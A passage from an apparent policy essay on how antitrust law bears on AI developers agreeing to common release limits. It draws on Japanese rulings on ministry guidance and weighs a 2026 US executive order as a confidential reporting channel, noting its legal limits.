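In 1980 the Tokyo High Court found that the industry's production limits were illegal, but acquitted the defendants because they had good reason to think that MITI's involvement made the limits legal. In 1984 the Supreme Court largely upheld convictions for price-fixing. It added that companies might escape blame if they had only cooperated with lawful guidance, which the price-fixers had not done.

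Japanese law is therefore somewhat more lenient than American law toward companies that follow officials' requests. A company is safest if it follows the ministry's request on its own, and takes more risk if it then meets its rivals to decide how they will all comply. AI developers in any country could apply the same distinction by each dealing with an official separately and letting the official speak to the others.

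### The executive order as an official channel

A US executive order from June 2026 set out a voluntary framework that could serve this purpose. *Pacing the Frontier* also asks the government to build on existing work to monitor the release of frontier models.

Each developer could give officials its test results in confidence, and officials could then tell the others whether everyone was keeping to a limit. This would help developers detect breaches, which they can't easily do themselves, without exchanging plans or trade secrets. It would also look less like a cartel than direct talks between rivals.

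But an executive order can't suspend the Sherman Act. Developers who used the framework to agree on a common limit would still need a law or an agreement under the Defense Production Act to be safe from lawsuits. A new president could also withdraw the order, and developers outside the United States would have little reason to take part.

It might not stay voluntary in practice either, because a developer that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model may not feel free to refuse.
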